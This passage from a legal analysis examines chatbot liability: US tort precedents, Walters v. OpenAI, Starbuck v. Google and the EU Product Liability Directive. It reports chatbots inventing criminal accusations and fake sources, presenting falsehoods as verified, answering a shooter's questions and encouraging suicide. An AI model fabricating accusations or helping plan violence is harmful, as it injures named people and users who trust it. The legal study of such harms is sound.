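Manufacturers have sometimes had to design their products with crimes in mind. After an arsonist set fire to a hotel in Tucson, the Ninth Circuit upheld a verdict against Monsanto, which had made the fiber in the hotel's carpet (d'Hedouville v. Pioneer Hotel, 1977). A carpet has to resist fire no matter who starts it. Georgia's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to software in Maynard v. Snapchat (2022). Snapchat let users display their speed on a photo, and a driver who was allegedly trying to record more than 100 miles per hour hit another car and injured its driver. The court held that a manufacturer's duty to design with reasonable care extends to reasonably foreseeable misuse by third parties, and it let the injured driver's suit continue.

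Makers have also won such cases, for different reasons. In McCarthy v. Olin (1997), victims of a shooting on a Long Island commuter train sued the maker of the gunman's unusually destructive bullets. The Second Circuit held that the bullets weren't defective, because they were meant to cause severe wounds. In Port Authority v. Arcadian (1999), the Third Circuit held that fertilizer makers weren't liable for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, because they could not reasonably have foreseen the bombers' use of their product.

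The Tylenol murders of 1982 made poisoning foreseeable to every maker of capsules. Johnson & Johnson then added several seals to its packaging, but someone got past them in 1986 and killed Diane Elsroth with cyanide. A federal judge in New York ruled for the company in Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson (1988). The company had to make tampering harder, which it had done, but not impossible.

*Olin* is a poor precedent for OpenAI because helping a user plan violence is not part of ChatGPT's purpose. The fertilizer case is also a poor precedent, because OpenAI has its own policies against violence. *Maynard* is the closest case for the plaintiffs, although Snapchat's feature arguably encouraged speeding, while explanations of guns are useful to hunters and novelists as well as murderers. *Elsroth* could help OpenAI most if it can show that it had serious safeguards and that Ikner got past them. Askins's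 account makes that difficult, because she describes a user who asked plain questions and got answers. A user who had disguised his purpose with elaborate tricks would be closer to the poisoner in *Elsroth* who defeated the seals.

### Outputs that no engineer could predict

OpenAI could also argue that nobody can foresee a sentence that the software draws at random, but a company can foresee a category of reply and roughly how often it will occur. If foreseeability required predicting the exact words, even a good recipe would be unforeseeable, because a 200-word reply is usually one that no chatbot has written before.

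It is difficult to choose how broadly to define the category of harm that a developer must foresee. "Harmful content" is so broad that every injury is foreseeable, and "these answers to this student about this campus" is so narrow that none is. A company's own tests offer a sensible middle level. OpenAI's March 2023 safety report on GPT-4 listed content useful for planning attacks among the harmful outputs that testers could get from an early version. After that, OpenAI could hardly call this category unforeseeable, even though GPT-4o was a later model and nobody had tested Ikner's exact questions.

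Companies don't necessarily benefit from skipping tests under this approach, because negligence and the Third Restatement also cover risks that a company should have discovered. But a company has a defense if careful testing would have missed the whole category of risk.

Randomness in the model's answers may have played little part in the FSU case. If engineers restored Ikner's conversations and sampled the answers again, they would probably get much the same facts about guns and campus life nearly every time, but what the user would do with those facts was unpredictable.

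*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo et al., 2026) argues that invented legal citations are a foreseeable engineering risk, not a random glitch. The paper uses a drastically simplified language model with one attention head, the component that determines how much each earlier token influences the next. The model chooses among four kinds of content, each represented by a short list of numbers: neutral facts, correct law, a difficult legal question and falsehood. At every step, it picks the kind that best matches a weighted average of the text so far, with no random sampling.

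The example imitates Mata v. Avianca, in which New York lawyers filed a brief citing six court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. The calculation gives two steps of neutral facts, six of correct law, and then a fabrication. A lawyer who checked only the first few paragraphs would find nothing wrong.

This example shows that a system with no randomness can produce good output at first and then switch to bad. It doesn't show that ChatGPT works this way, because Restrepo and colleagues chose the numbers by hand and didn't test a real model. The result depends heavily on those choices. If the first number for falsehood were 0.7 instead of 0.9, the model would go on producing correct law forever. Restrepo and colleagues also call the difficult question the main source of instability, but in their example it delays the fabrication. Without it, the same arithmetic reaches a falsehood after two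 steps of correct law.

The model also does not estimate a failure rate, which a risk-utility test would need. Restrepo and colleagues direct their main legal conclusion at lawyers, who must check what they file, and they note that courts have no settled product liability doctrine for AI research tools. The court records they cite support their claim about foreseeability better than their physics does. A company selling legal software in 2026 can foresee invented cases because lawyers have been filing them since 2023.

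## Walters v. OpenAI and Starbuck v. Google: false statements and warnings

Language models sometimes state falsehoods as if they were facts, errors that engineers call hallucinations. An invented court case mainly hurts the lawyer who cites it and the client, while an invented accusation hurts the person it names, who may never have used the chatbot. Two men have sued over such accusations for defamation, meaning false statements that damage a reputation. Mark Walters lost to OpenAI in Georgia in May 2025, partly because OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Google made the same argument against Robby Starbuck in Delaware, but in July 2026 a judge declined to end the case on that basis.

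### The embezzlement that ChatGPT invented

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of the website AmmoLand, was looking into a lawsuit that a gun rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation, had filed against Washington State's attorney general. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarized them correctly, and then gave it a link to the document. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) recounts that ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents. Riehl tried the link twice more, and ChatGPT produced a summary falsely stating that the complaint accused Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money.

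When Riehl asked for news reports, ChatGPT told him that its knowledge stopped in September 2021, well before the lawsuit. He sat on the foundation's board and already found the claim suspicious. Within 90 minutes he knew it was false, and he never published it.

Walters sued anyway. Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court refused to dismiss the case in January 2024 without giving detailed reasons, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward*. On May 19, 2025, she granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case before trial when the facts aren't genuinely in dispute and the law favors one side. She gave three reasons, each sufficient on its own, as Tedone (2026) explains in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*.

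Cason's first reason was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact. Her ruling depended on his knowledge. He knew from experience that ChatGPT invents things, he had seen OpenAI's warnings, and ChatGPT had just told him that it couldn't open the link. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI had made the much broader suggestion that ChatGPT's outputs are "probabilistic" and so can never really be factual assertions. That can't be right, because a reader who sees a sentence about embezzlement has no reason to care how the software picked the words.

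Her second reason was that Walters had not proved fault. The ABA Journal reports that his lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. Cason replied that a publisher is not negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". Otherwise OpenAI would have to pay for every false output however careful it had been, which she said "is not a negligence standard" (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*).

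Her answer is correct, but it rejects only the claim that releasing ChatGPT was negligent in itself. OpenAI could still have been careless in how it built ChatGPT. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called its efforts to reduce hallucinations "industry-leading". Goldman points out that OpenAI, as the biggest company in the field, more or less sets the industry standard and will therefore usually meet it. But Judge Learned Hand held in 1932, in a case about tugboats without working radios, that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. A better-prepared plaintiff could have made that argument about the chatbot industry.

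Because Walters was a public figure with a large radio audience, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. He cited OpenAI's warnings as evidence, arguing that it was hard to imagine a defendant more aware of circulating falsehoods (Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*). But Reason's *The A.I. Defamation Cases Are Here* observed early in the case that knowing ChatGPT makes mistakes is different from knowing it will make a particular one. Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this output was probably false.

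In a product liability case, the same warnings could hurt OpenAI, because a company that tells users its chatbot invents facts comes close to admitting that the risk was foreseeable.

The third reason was damages. Walters conceded that he had suffered none, and he had not asked for a retraction, which Georgia requires before a plaintiff can recover punitive damages. Goldman thought he should have dropped the suit at that point. His case was so weak that it gives little guidance for a stronger one, and a county trial court's ruling does not bind other courts.

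### Twenty-two accusations against Robby Starbuck

Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programs, first complained about Google's chatbot, then called Bard, in December 2023. It had linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer and had written arguments for executing Starbuck. He posted about this on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried and failed to help, and that she had resigned.

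Starbuck's *Complaint*, filed on October 22, 2025, is based on 22 statements that Google's newer chatbots produced between August 14 and October 17 of that year, not on those early statements. They include claims that he had been convicted of assault, had shot a man in the leg, and had been accused of raping a minor. Four of the 22 put him at the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol, though he says he was in Tennessee that day. His lawyers had written to Google on July 31 and August 12, so all 22 statements came after both letters.

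According to Starbuck, some readers took the accusations seriously. A woman asked him whether it was true that "all those women" had accused him. Her mothers' group had been deciding whether to support his business causes, and one member had found a biography of him written by Google's AI. A stranger told him he had read on Google AI that Starbuck joined the riot, and believed it.

Google asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argued that Starbuck had not said who received the 22 statements, had not shown actual malice, and had not alleged the damage that Tennessee law requires. It also relied on *Walters*. Google said it warned users that its AI could be inaccurate, so no reasonable reader would rely on the outputs and nobody could infer malice from them. (In Gavalas, it likewise answered a lawsuit by saying that AI models are not perfect.)

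Judge Meghan Adams denied the motion in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* on July 24 (Adams, 2026). She left the question of Google's warnings for later because she had no evidence of what they said, how prominent they were, or whether the people reading about Starbuck saw them. Cason had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, whereas Adams had only a complaint, which she had to read in Starbuck's favor. Delaware also does not require proof that a reader believed the accusation, as long as a reader would understand it as defamatory.

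On actual malice, Adams wrote that "the guidepost here is possibility". She had not seen the two letters, but they might have listed the same accusations and reached people at Google who could have stopped the accusations and did not. Her ruling therefore does not decide whether Google was at fault. Starbuck still has to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, and Google conceded only for this motion that an AI's output can be defamatory.

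| | Walters | Starbuck |
|---|---|---|
| False statements at issue | One exchange | 22 statements over about nine weeks |
| Readers | One, who soon disproved the claim | At least two people who raised the claims with him, by his account |
| Earlier notice to the company | None shown | Posts on X from 2023, then two lawyers' letters |
| Warnings | In evidence, along with ChatGPT's own statements about its limits | Asserted by Google, not yet in evidence |
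| Stage of the ruling | After the evidence | On the complaint alone |

Repetition matters partly because it is evidence about the failure rate. If Google's chatbots invented an accusation in one of every 10,000 answers about Starbuck, it would have taken about 220,000 questions to collect 22 of them, so the actual rate was probably far higher. But the complaint doesn't give the number of questions, and several of the statements may have come from the same conversation, so they may not be separate failures.

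The weakest evidence in the complaint is Gemini's statements that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately engineered the bias. Adams was willing to treat both statements as possibly true. Google objected that Starbuck wanted the court to believe these statements but disbelieve everything else the chatbot said. This is a good objection, because a language model with no access to usage records generates such a number in the same way it generates false claims about a person, such as one about an ex-wife who does not exist.

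Starbuck has slightly better evidence of bias. Bard argued for his execution and refused to argue for a Democratic politician's. But a single pair of sampled answers proves little.

### Bringing the design question into defamation

Walters and Starbuck both sued for defamation rather than for a defective product. Section 402A covers physical harm to people and property, so it doesn't cover a damaged reputation. Defamation was historically a strict liability claim, but a plaintiff today typically has to prove at least negligence, as Dickinson (2026) notes in *Law Proofing the Future*. The Supreme Court added fault requirements from 1964 onward because publishers who fear paying for every honest mistake will also hold back true statements.

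Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thinks an AI system's design can be considered in deciding whether the company was at fault. He builds on the work of law professor Eugene Volokh and on old cases about machines and printing errors. In a 1983 Georgia case, a phone book had printed a transmission shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". The error was unintentional, but a company can be liable for what its careless processes publish. In Dickinson's view, an AI company should be liable if a defective design caused the false statement. Even if no better design was available, it should be liable if it learned of the statement and kept publishing it when it could have corrected it.

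A clinic at New York University's law school had urged Cason to avoid both sides' "all-or-nothing" positions and ask whether an alternative design would have prevented the accusation, according to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* (2025). That question would have suited the facts. ChatGPT first told Riehl, correctly, that it couldn't open the link, and it invented a summary only after he persisted. A safeguard that blocked summaries of documents the software had never received would have prevented the accusation without affecting the text that Riehl pasted in. Walters needed an expert to testify that such a safeguard was feasible in May 2023 and would not cause much over-refusal.

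Starbuck's complaint comes closer to proposing a better design. He alleges that other chatbots consult public sources before answering, and that they refused to repeat Google's accusations. If they did so consistently over many trials, that would be good evidence of a feasible alternative. He could also propose that Google's software check that any cited article exists before outputting a criminal accusation against a named person. Google would have difficulty arguing that this check is infeasible, because it runs the world's most popular search engine. The check would miss cases where the model misstates the contents of a real article, but Starbuck alleges that Google's chatbots invented articles and attributed some of them to real journalists.

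Google complained that Starbuck had not explained how it could have fixed the problem. Adams answered in a footnote that she knew of no binding authority requiring him to do so at this stage.

Under another proposal that Dickinson describes, from Mihailis Diamantis, an AI system would be considered reasonable if it causes less harm at a task than the weighted average of the humans and machines that do it. This test works badly for defamation, because a chatbot that libels fewer people than the average blogger would pass even if it kept telling users for months that one innocent man was a rapist.

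### What a general warning tells a reader

Cason's ruling is a much better precedent for specific warnings than for general ones. Riehl learned during the conversation that ChatGPT had not read the document and that its knowledge ended before the lawsuit began, which showed that this particular summary was unreliable. From a general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes, a reader learns that some answers are wrong but not which ones.

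Even a notice that gave an accurate error rate could mislead. Suppose users ask a chatbot about 100,000 people, 100 of whom have faced a public accusation of rape, and the chatbot reports all 100. Suppose it also invents such an accusation for one in 1,000 of the rest, or about 100 more people. Its answers about rape accusations are 99.9% accurate overall, yet half of the accusations it reports are false. A reader who saw "99.9% accurate" under the text box would almost certainly believe the accusations.

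OpenAI's terms tell users to check outputs for accuracy, which is reasonable advice, but Starbuck says that when users asked Google's chatbot for its sources, it invented those too. Many readers will accept a list of famous newspapers without checking the links, although a link that leads nowhere should make a careful reader suspicious. One answer put his presence near the Capitol under the heading "What We Know for Sure". A general notice is less able to correct a false impression when the chatbot makes an accusation look verified.

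AEI defends the *Walters* ruling, arguing that it rewards companies for being open about errors and encourages journalists to check facts. This argument is sensible for journalists, who check facts for a living and can be sued for libel if they don't, but less convincing for a mothers' group looking up a stranger.

In any case, the person with the most to lose doesn't see the warning. A parent who knows the risk of a vaccine can refuse the dose, but Starbuck could not protect himself by reading a disclaimer in someone else's conversation. The accusation could also hurt him even if readers didn't believe it. If the mothers' group had thought there was a one-in-five chance that he had assaulted women, it would probably have supported someone else. Goldman notes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat defamation claims, lawsuits of this kind are finished. Courts should be reluctant to give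 disclaimers that effect, since a newspaper could hardly escape libel law by printing on every page that some of its stories may be false.

### When notice makes an error correctable

Google learns from a specific complaint whom its chatbots are defaming. It can then start by preventing one kind of false claim about one man, instead of having to prevent every hallucination about hundreds of millions of people.

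Dickinson, following Volokh, compares a company that keeps publishing a known falsehood to an owner who leaves defamatory graffiti on a wall. The comparison is imperfect because graffiti stays the same, whereas Google's chatbots produced new fictitious accusers and crimes from one day to the next. Google had no single sentence to delete, but it could have lowered the probability of all such answers, for example by blocking any criminal accusation against Starbuck that lacked a real source.

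If Google had to suppress every statement that someone complained about, a politician with a real conviction could have mentions of it removed before an election. Notice should therefore oblige a company to investigate the complaint and correct what it finds to be false. Investigating is slow and expensive when the facts are in dispute, but it takes minutes when the only evidence for a crime is an article that doesn't exist.

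How much Starbuck's letters help him depends on what they said and when he sent them. If they mentioned only the riot, Google can argue that it had no notice of the invented shooting. That would be a weak defense to a negligence claim, because a company that knows its chatbot makes up crimes about a man should expect it to make up more. Actual malice is harder to prove because it depends on what Google knew about the particular statement. Two days after the second letter, Google could fairly say that it was still investigating, but the accusation about the shooting came 11 weeks after the first letter.

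Starbuck also has to show actual malice in the people responsible for the publication, but no employee approves a chatbot's answers before they go out. Google argued that letters to its legal department did not show what the people responsible for its AI knew. Adams left the question open. If only the engineers' knowledge counted, a company could avoid actual malice by keeping its lawyers from passing complaints on to them.

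## The European Union's Product Liability Directive

OpenAI and Google have both told American judges that product liability law does not fit a chatbot. That will soon be harder to argue in the European Union. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) counts software as a product and covers products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. It replaces the 1985 directive that the High Court applied to infected blood, and it keeps strict liability.

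A directive opens with recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs that guide courts without binding them. Under recital 13, software is a product whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system is its manufacturer. An injured person can also sue the maker of a defective component, such as a language model inside another company's app.

The same recital excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, and a chatbot company will argue that its answers are information too. The company can cite a 2021 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about an Austrian newspaper that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. An American court had earlier ruled similarly on a mushroom guide.

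An injured user's family has a good reply to a company that claims its whole chatbot app falls outside the Directive. The European Parliament and Council included software because it can cause damage "through its execution", and a chatbot's answer exists only because the software ran. The company can then argue only that this particular harm came from information.

### Which chatbots the directive covers

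The directive originally covered products placed on the market after December 9, while the old law continued to cover those placed on the market before December 9, so neither applied to a product launched on that day. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, published in the Official Journal in May 2026, corrected this by changing the directive's date to December 8.

Lawmakers have not postponed the directive, and each member state must write it into national law by December 9. Only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by about August, according to a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve others had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Some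 of these countries may have acted since.

In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. Judges there must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows, but the wording may not let them treat a chatbot as a product.

A chatbot released before December 9 stays under the old law until its maker substantially modifies it. Unless other safety rules set a different threshold, an update is a substantial modification only if it meets two conditions. It must change the product in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and it must create a new hazard, change an existing one or increase the risk. A company could therefore argue that a chatbot from 2025 remains under the old law as long as every update makes it safer. That argument is weaker if the company replaces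 the whole model under the same name.

### The safety people are entitled to expect

Article 7 keeps the old directive's test of whether a product provides the safety that "a person is entitled to expect". It adds that a product is defective if it lacks the safety that EU or national law requires. The expectation test concerns the public at large, so the victim's own expectations do not decide the question. Courts must still consider all the circumstances. The injured person doesn't have to describe a safer design, but the company can argue that a safer one was impossible. The disagreement between the English judges in the blood and hip cases could easily recur elsewhere in Europe.

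Under the directive, foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator losing concentration or children behaving in predictable ways. OpenAI's argument that a 16-year-old broke its terms of use would be weak under this rule, especially since Article 15 bars companies from limiting their liability by contract. The rule less clearly covers a user who spends hours devising tricks to defeat the safeguards.

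Courts must also consider the specific needs of the group for whom the maker intends the product. This factor is useful in a claim against the maker of a companion app aimed at teenagers. The maker of a general chatbot can argue that it had no particular group in mind. A family suing that maker would do better to rely on foreseeable use, since the maker knows that children and distressed people use the chatbot.

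A product's ability to keep learning after release also counts in judging whether it is defective. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm that behavior causes. The recital concerns products that change after release, so it does not apply to an output just because it is random, since sampling leaves the model unchanged. It fits a chatbot's memory better, because what the software stores about a user alters its later answers. But the legislators' reason for the rule was that people could legitimately expect a maker to design its algorithms to prevent hazardous behavior, and that expectation applies just as well to a model whose weights never change.

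Warnings count for much less than they would under Geistfeld's proposal. According to recital 31, a company can't avoid liability by "listing all conceivable side effects", so even a notice with an accurate failure rate would not by itself make a defective chatbot safe. The directive might still create a version of Geistfeld's perfection tax. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, courts must take any failure to do so into account. A company that sells a suicide filter to chatbot makers would have reason to worry about this rule, although courts must weigh a failure with other circumstances and it doesn't automatically make the product defective.

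Under Article 7(3), a court may compare an earlier model with a better one, but it may not find the earlier model defective solely because the better one exists.

### Boston Scientific and "abnormal" risk

In 2015 the Court of Justice had to decide whether a heart implant can be defective when nobody has found anything wrong with it. Hunton & Williams' *European Court Ruling On Product Liability For Defective Medical Devices* (2015) sets out the facts of the case, Boston Scientific. In July 2005 the maker wrote to doctors that a component sealing its pacemakers might degrade, which could drain the battery and make the device fail without warning. It recommended that they consider replacing them. A switch in some of its defibrillators could also stick and prevent a life-saving shock, but for those the maker recommended only deactivating the switch. German patients had their devices replaced,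 and their health insurers asked the maker to pay.

The court ruled that the insurers did not have to show a fault in any particular device. Patients are entitled to expect a particularly high level of safety because of what the implants do and how vulnerable the patients are. The lack of safety came from the devices' "abnormal potential for damage", as the court put it in a passage quoted in the commentary *Don't skip a beat*. If products in the same group or production series have a potential defect, a court may classify all of them as defective. The maker therefore had to pay for the operations to replace the pacemakers. For the defibrillators, the German courts had to decide whether deactivating the switch would have been enough. Recital 30 of the new directive contains a slightly narrower version of the rule, for products from the same series as one "already proven to be defective".

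Under this reasoning, if the risk belongs to the whole series, it doesn't matter that engineers can resend a dead user's message and get a hundred good replies. But the risk must still be abnormal, which requires a comparison. The law firm Michelmores reports that the implants were 17 to 20 times more likely to fail than normal.

The closest equivalent to a normal implant is another chatbot of the same kind, or the company's own previous version. Comparing a chatbot with copies of itself would never show that it was abnormal, because every copy has the same failure rate. By that standard, a maker could escape liability by putting the same bad seal in every pacemaker it sold. If one chatbot fails 20 times per million conversations and its rivals fail once per million, it is about as abnormal as the implants were. A gap that large is also much easier to prove. It would take about 230,000 conversations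 with each chatbot, by the same rough calculation that gave 12 million when one failed twice as often as the other.

Comparing the app with its rivals won't help the family if they all fail equally often. A better reading of the judgment is that a risk is abnormal when it exceeds what the public is entitled to accept as normal, and that rivals' failure rates are only evidence of that level. The court began with what patients could expect, given the device's function and their vulnerability. On this reading, a companion app for lonely teenagers could be abnormally dangerous at a failure rate that would be tolerable in a coding assistant, even if every other companion app failed as often.

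Lucas Bergkamp, a lawyer at Hunton & Williams, thinks the court was careless. His *Is There a Defect in the European Court's Defect Test?* (2015) suggests that the test may itself be defective. His firm asks whether every thermostat in a line of home thermostats would count as defective if the line had a 1% chance of measuring the temperature wrongly. They probably would not, because the court was concerned with the potential for damage, and a slightly cold room seldom injures anyone. Still, the objection has some force, because the court never said how much extra risk is abnormal. The judgment therefore doesn't give chatbot companies an acceptable failure rate.

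Every user of an abnormally dangerous chatbot would have a defective product, but the financial consequences would be milder than for pacemakers. The company can replace the model with an update, whereas replacing a pacemaker requires surgery, so only people the chatbot had harmed would have much to claim.

### One answer that nobody can reproduce

Suppose the opening case of the family and the chatbot happens in Hungary in 2027, with a chatbot released that year. The family has a screenshot of the fatal answer. The company has since replaced the model, and nobody can reproduce the answer.

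The family would begin by asking for evidence. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents a plausible case can obtain relevant evidence that the company holds, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. If a user died by suicide after the model encouraged it, a screenshot of the answer should be enough to make the case plausible. The family could request the full conversation, the model's settings, any flags from the company's monitors, and the company's tests on conversations with suicidal users. The court must weigh the company's trade secrets and other users' privacy, but it can protect both with redactions and restricted access.

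Recital 42 also covers new documents that the company creates "by compiling or classifying the available evidence", such as a count of how often its monitor flagged similar conversations. It is less clear that a court could make the company restore the old model and sample the answer 10,000 times, because that would produce new evidence. Even so, the duty to disclose evidence is a large change for some countries. According to Reed Smith, Belgium's government has acknowledged that the duty goes beyond the country's existing rules.

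The family still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. Article 10 provides several presumptions to help, all of which the company may rebut.

| What the family shows | What the court presumes | Main difficulty here |
|---|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | Defect | The company may no longer have the old model |
| The chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | Few such rules clearly apply to a general chatbot |
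| An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use | Defect | The company will say that even a sound model gives such answers occasionally |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | One answer may not make a defect likely |
| The chatbot was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation | Courts have few similar cases to consult |

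The legislators' example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle, the same kind of accident that led to the American malfunction doctrine. A person injured by a bottle doesn't have to show that another one would explode, so it should not matter that the engineers can't reproduce the AI system's harmful answer. However, recital 46 justifies the presumption of defectiveness on the ground that it applies where the existence of a defect is "undisputed", and the company would certainly dispute that its system was defective.

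If the court applied the presumption anyway, a hundred good replays would not be enough to rebut it. The company would need to measure the failure rate in a large sample of similar conversations, which only the company can do. Even then, a low rate would rebut the presumption only if the court judged the chatbot as a whole. The rate would be irrelevant if the court looked at the single answer, as Burton looked at the single bag of blood.

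The presumption for excessive difficulty seems to have been written with AI in mind. Recital 48 lists machine learning among the sources of complexity, and a claimant can show excessive difficulty without explaining how the AI system works. The family would still have to show that a defect is likely. This standard helps claimants in countries whose courts usually demand a high degree of probability, but it may change little in Ireland, where civil claimants already have to show only that their case is more probable than not. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for "excessive difficulties", which Reed Smith thinks may conflict with the directive, since member states generally can't depart from it in either direction.

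The probability that a chatbot is defective, given one terrible answer, depends partly on how common badly designed chatbots are. Suppose nine of ten equally popular chatbots are well designed and injure 10 people a year each, while the tenth is badly designed and injures 1,000. Of the 1,090 people injured, 92% used the bad one, so a court that presumed a defect in every claim would usually be right. If only one chatbot in 100 were bad, the court would be right about half the time. Under that presumption, companies with well-designed chatbots would lose cases they should win unless they could produce their own failure rates, so they would have a strong reason to measure those rates.

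Causation would be somewhat easier to prove than in America. Suicide is plainly the kind of harm to expect from a chatbot that encourages it, although the company could rebut the presumption of causation with evidence that the user had a long history of suicidal thoughts, as OpenAI is trying to show in Raine. Under Article 13, the injured person's own fault can reduce the company's liability, but a third party's acts cannot. The rule on third parties would help the victims of a shooting like the one at Florida State University, if they could first prove that the chatbot was defective and contributed to the attack.

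### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sets safety rules for AI systems. These rules can matter in a product liability claim because a product is presumed defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. To use this presumption, the family would need to show that the company broke such a rule, but would not need to know the chatbot's failure rate.

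The Act's strictest duties, including risk management and human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the EU has postponed the main deadline for these systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. An ordinary chatbot is usually not high-risk, so in most chatbot cases the delay matters less than the Act's limited coverage. A voice feature that detects users' emotions might be high-risk, however.

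Some of the Act's rules do apply to ordinary chatbots. Its transparency rules require companies to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI. Enforcement of these rules began on August 2, 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). If a chatbot insists that it is human, a family could argue that the company has broken this duty, but the family would also have to persuade the court that the duty is a safety requirement meant to prevent suicide as well as deception. The Act also bans certain manipulative AI systems that cause significant harm, but that ban fits a system deliberately designed to create emotional dependence better than one random reply.

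A company that complies with the AI Act can still be liable under the Directive. Courts consider compliance, among other circumstances, when deciding whether a product is defective, but it is a complete defense only if the law's requirements caused the defect.

### Discoverable defects and continuing control

Under the development-risk defense, a company escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. Recital 52 refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance. A company also shouldn't escape liability just because nobody could have predicted the fatal answer, since sampling can reveal the model's tendency to give such answers. In late 2026 it would be very hard to claim that nobody could have discovered that a model encourages suicide or supports delusions, or that its safeguards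 weaken in long conversations. The defense is more plausible for a kind of harm that nobody has yet seen. The directive lets member states exclude the defense, as Finland will continue to do.

The defense also weakens over time, because a manufacturer keeps control of a product as long as it can supply updates. Discoveries made after a car left the factory once did not affect the carmaker's defense, but a chatbot in the cloud stays under its maker's control as long as it runs. If researchers discover a danger six months after release, the defense will probably no longer cover it.

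Companies usually also have a defense if the defect arose after they released the product. Article 11 removes this defense when the cause is software under the manufacturer's control or the lack of an update needed for safety. The rule would easily cover Waymo's August 2025 release, which introduced the school bus problem into cars already on the road. It is less clear whether it covers a model that becomes dangerous only because its maker has neglected it. In recital 51, the legislators focused mainly on security flaws and added that the directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates. A company may therefore leave an old model unrepaired, but it risks having to compensate people the model injures.

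### Which injuries count

The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. If an AI agent deleted the only copies of a family's photographs, the agent's manufacturer could therefore be liable.

Personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Recital 21 describes this as a medically certified condition that affects a person's general health and could require treatment. This would cover someone who needed hospital care for delusions, but not a user who was only upset by an answer. The rule matters because chatbots may cause psychiatric illness more often than death. Compensation for pain and suffering still depends on national law, so people with the same illness could receive very different amounts in different countries.

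The directive does not list damage to reputation as a compensable harm, so someone in Robby Starbuck's position would have to rely on national defamation law. Privacy violations, discrimination and purely financial losses do not qualify by themselves either.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

People with those other losses usually have to prove fault under national law. In 2022 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have helped them obtain evidence and prove causation. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

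Members of the European Parliament were still arguing about the withdrawal in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called it "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, nobody calls it innovative and people hold its manufacturer liable. The new Product Liability Directive will treat commercial chatbots much as the old one treated chargers, so her example is a little out of date.

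Van Sparrentak has a better argument for rules on testing and development. Recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate over harm before commercial release (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). The Product Liability Directive probably does not cover a system that its maker has neither placed on the market nor put into service. Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But that Act mainly empowers regulators to supervise and fine companies, and it gives injured people no right to compensation.

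## State lawsuits and bills that define defects in AI

Congress has not passed a law like the EU's directive, so state attorneys general have sued over AI harms under older laws. An attorney general can sue over what a company told the public, without having to connect a chatbot's answers to a death as a bereaved family must. At least ten states had sued OpenAI by mid-November 2026, all relying at least partly on consumer protection law.

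### Florida's evidence

Florida went first when Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in state court in Highlands County on June 1, 2026. Four of his ten counts use the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The rest include negligence and strict liability for design defect and failure to warn, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*.

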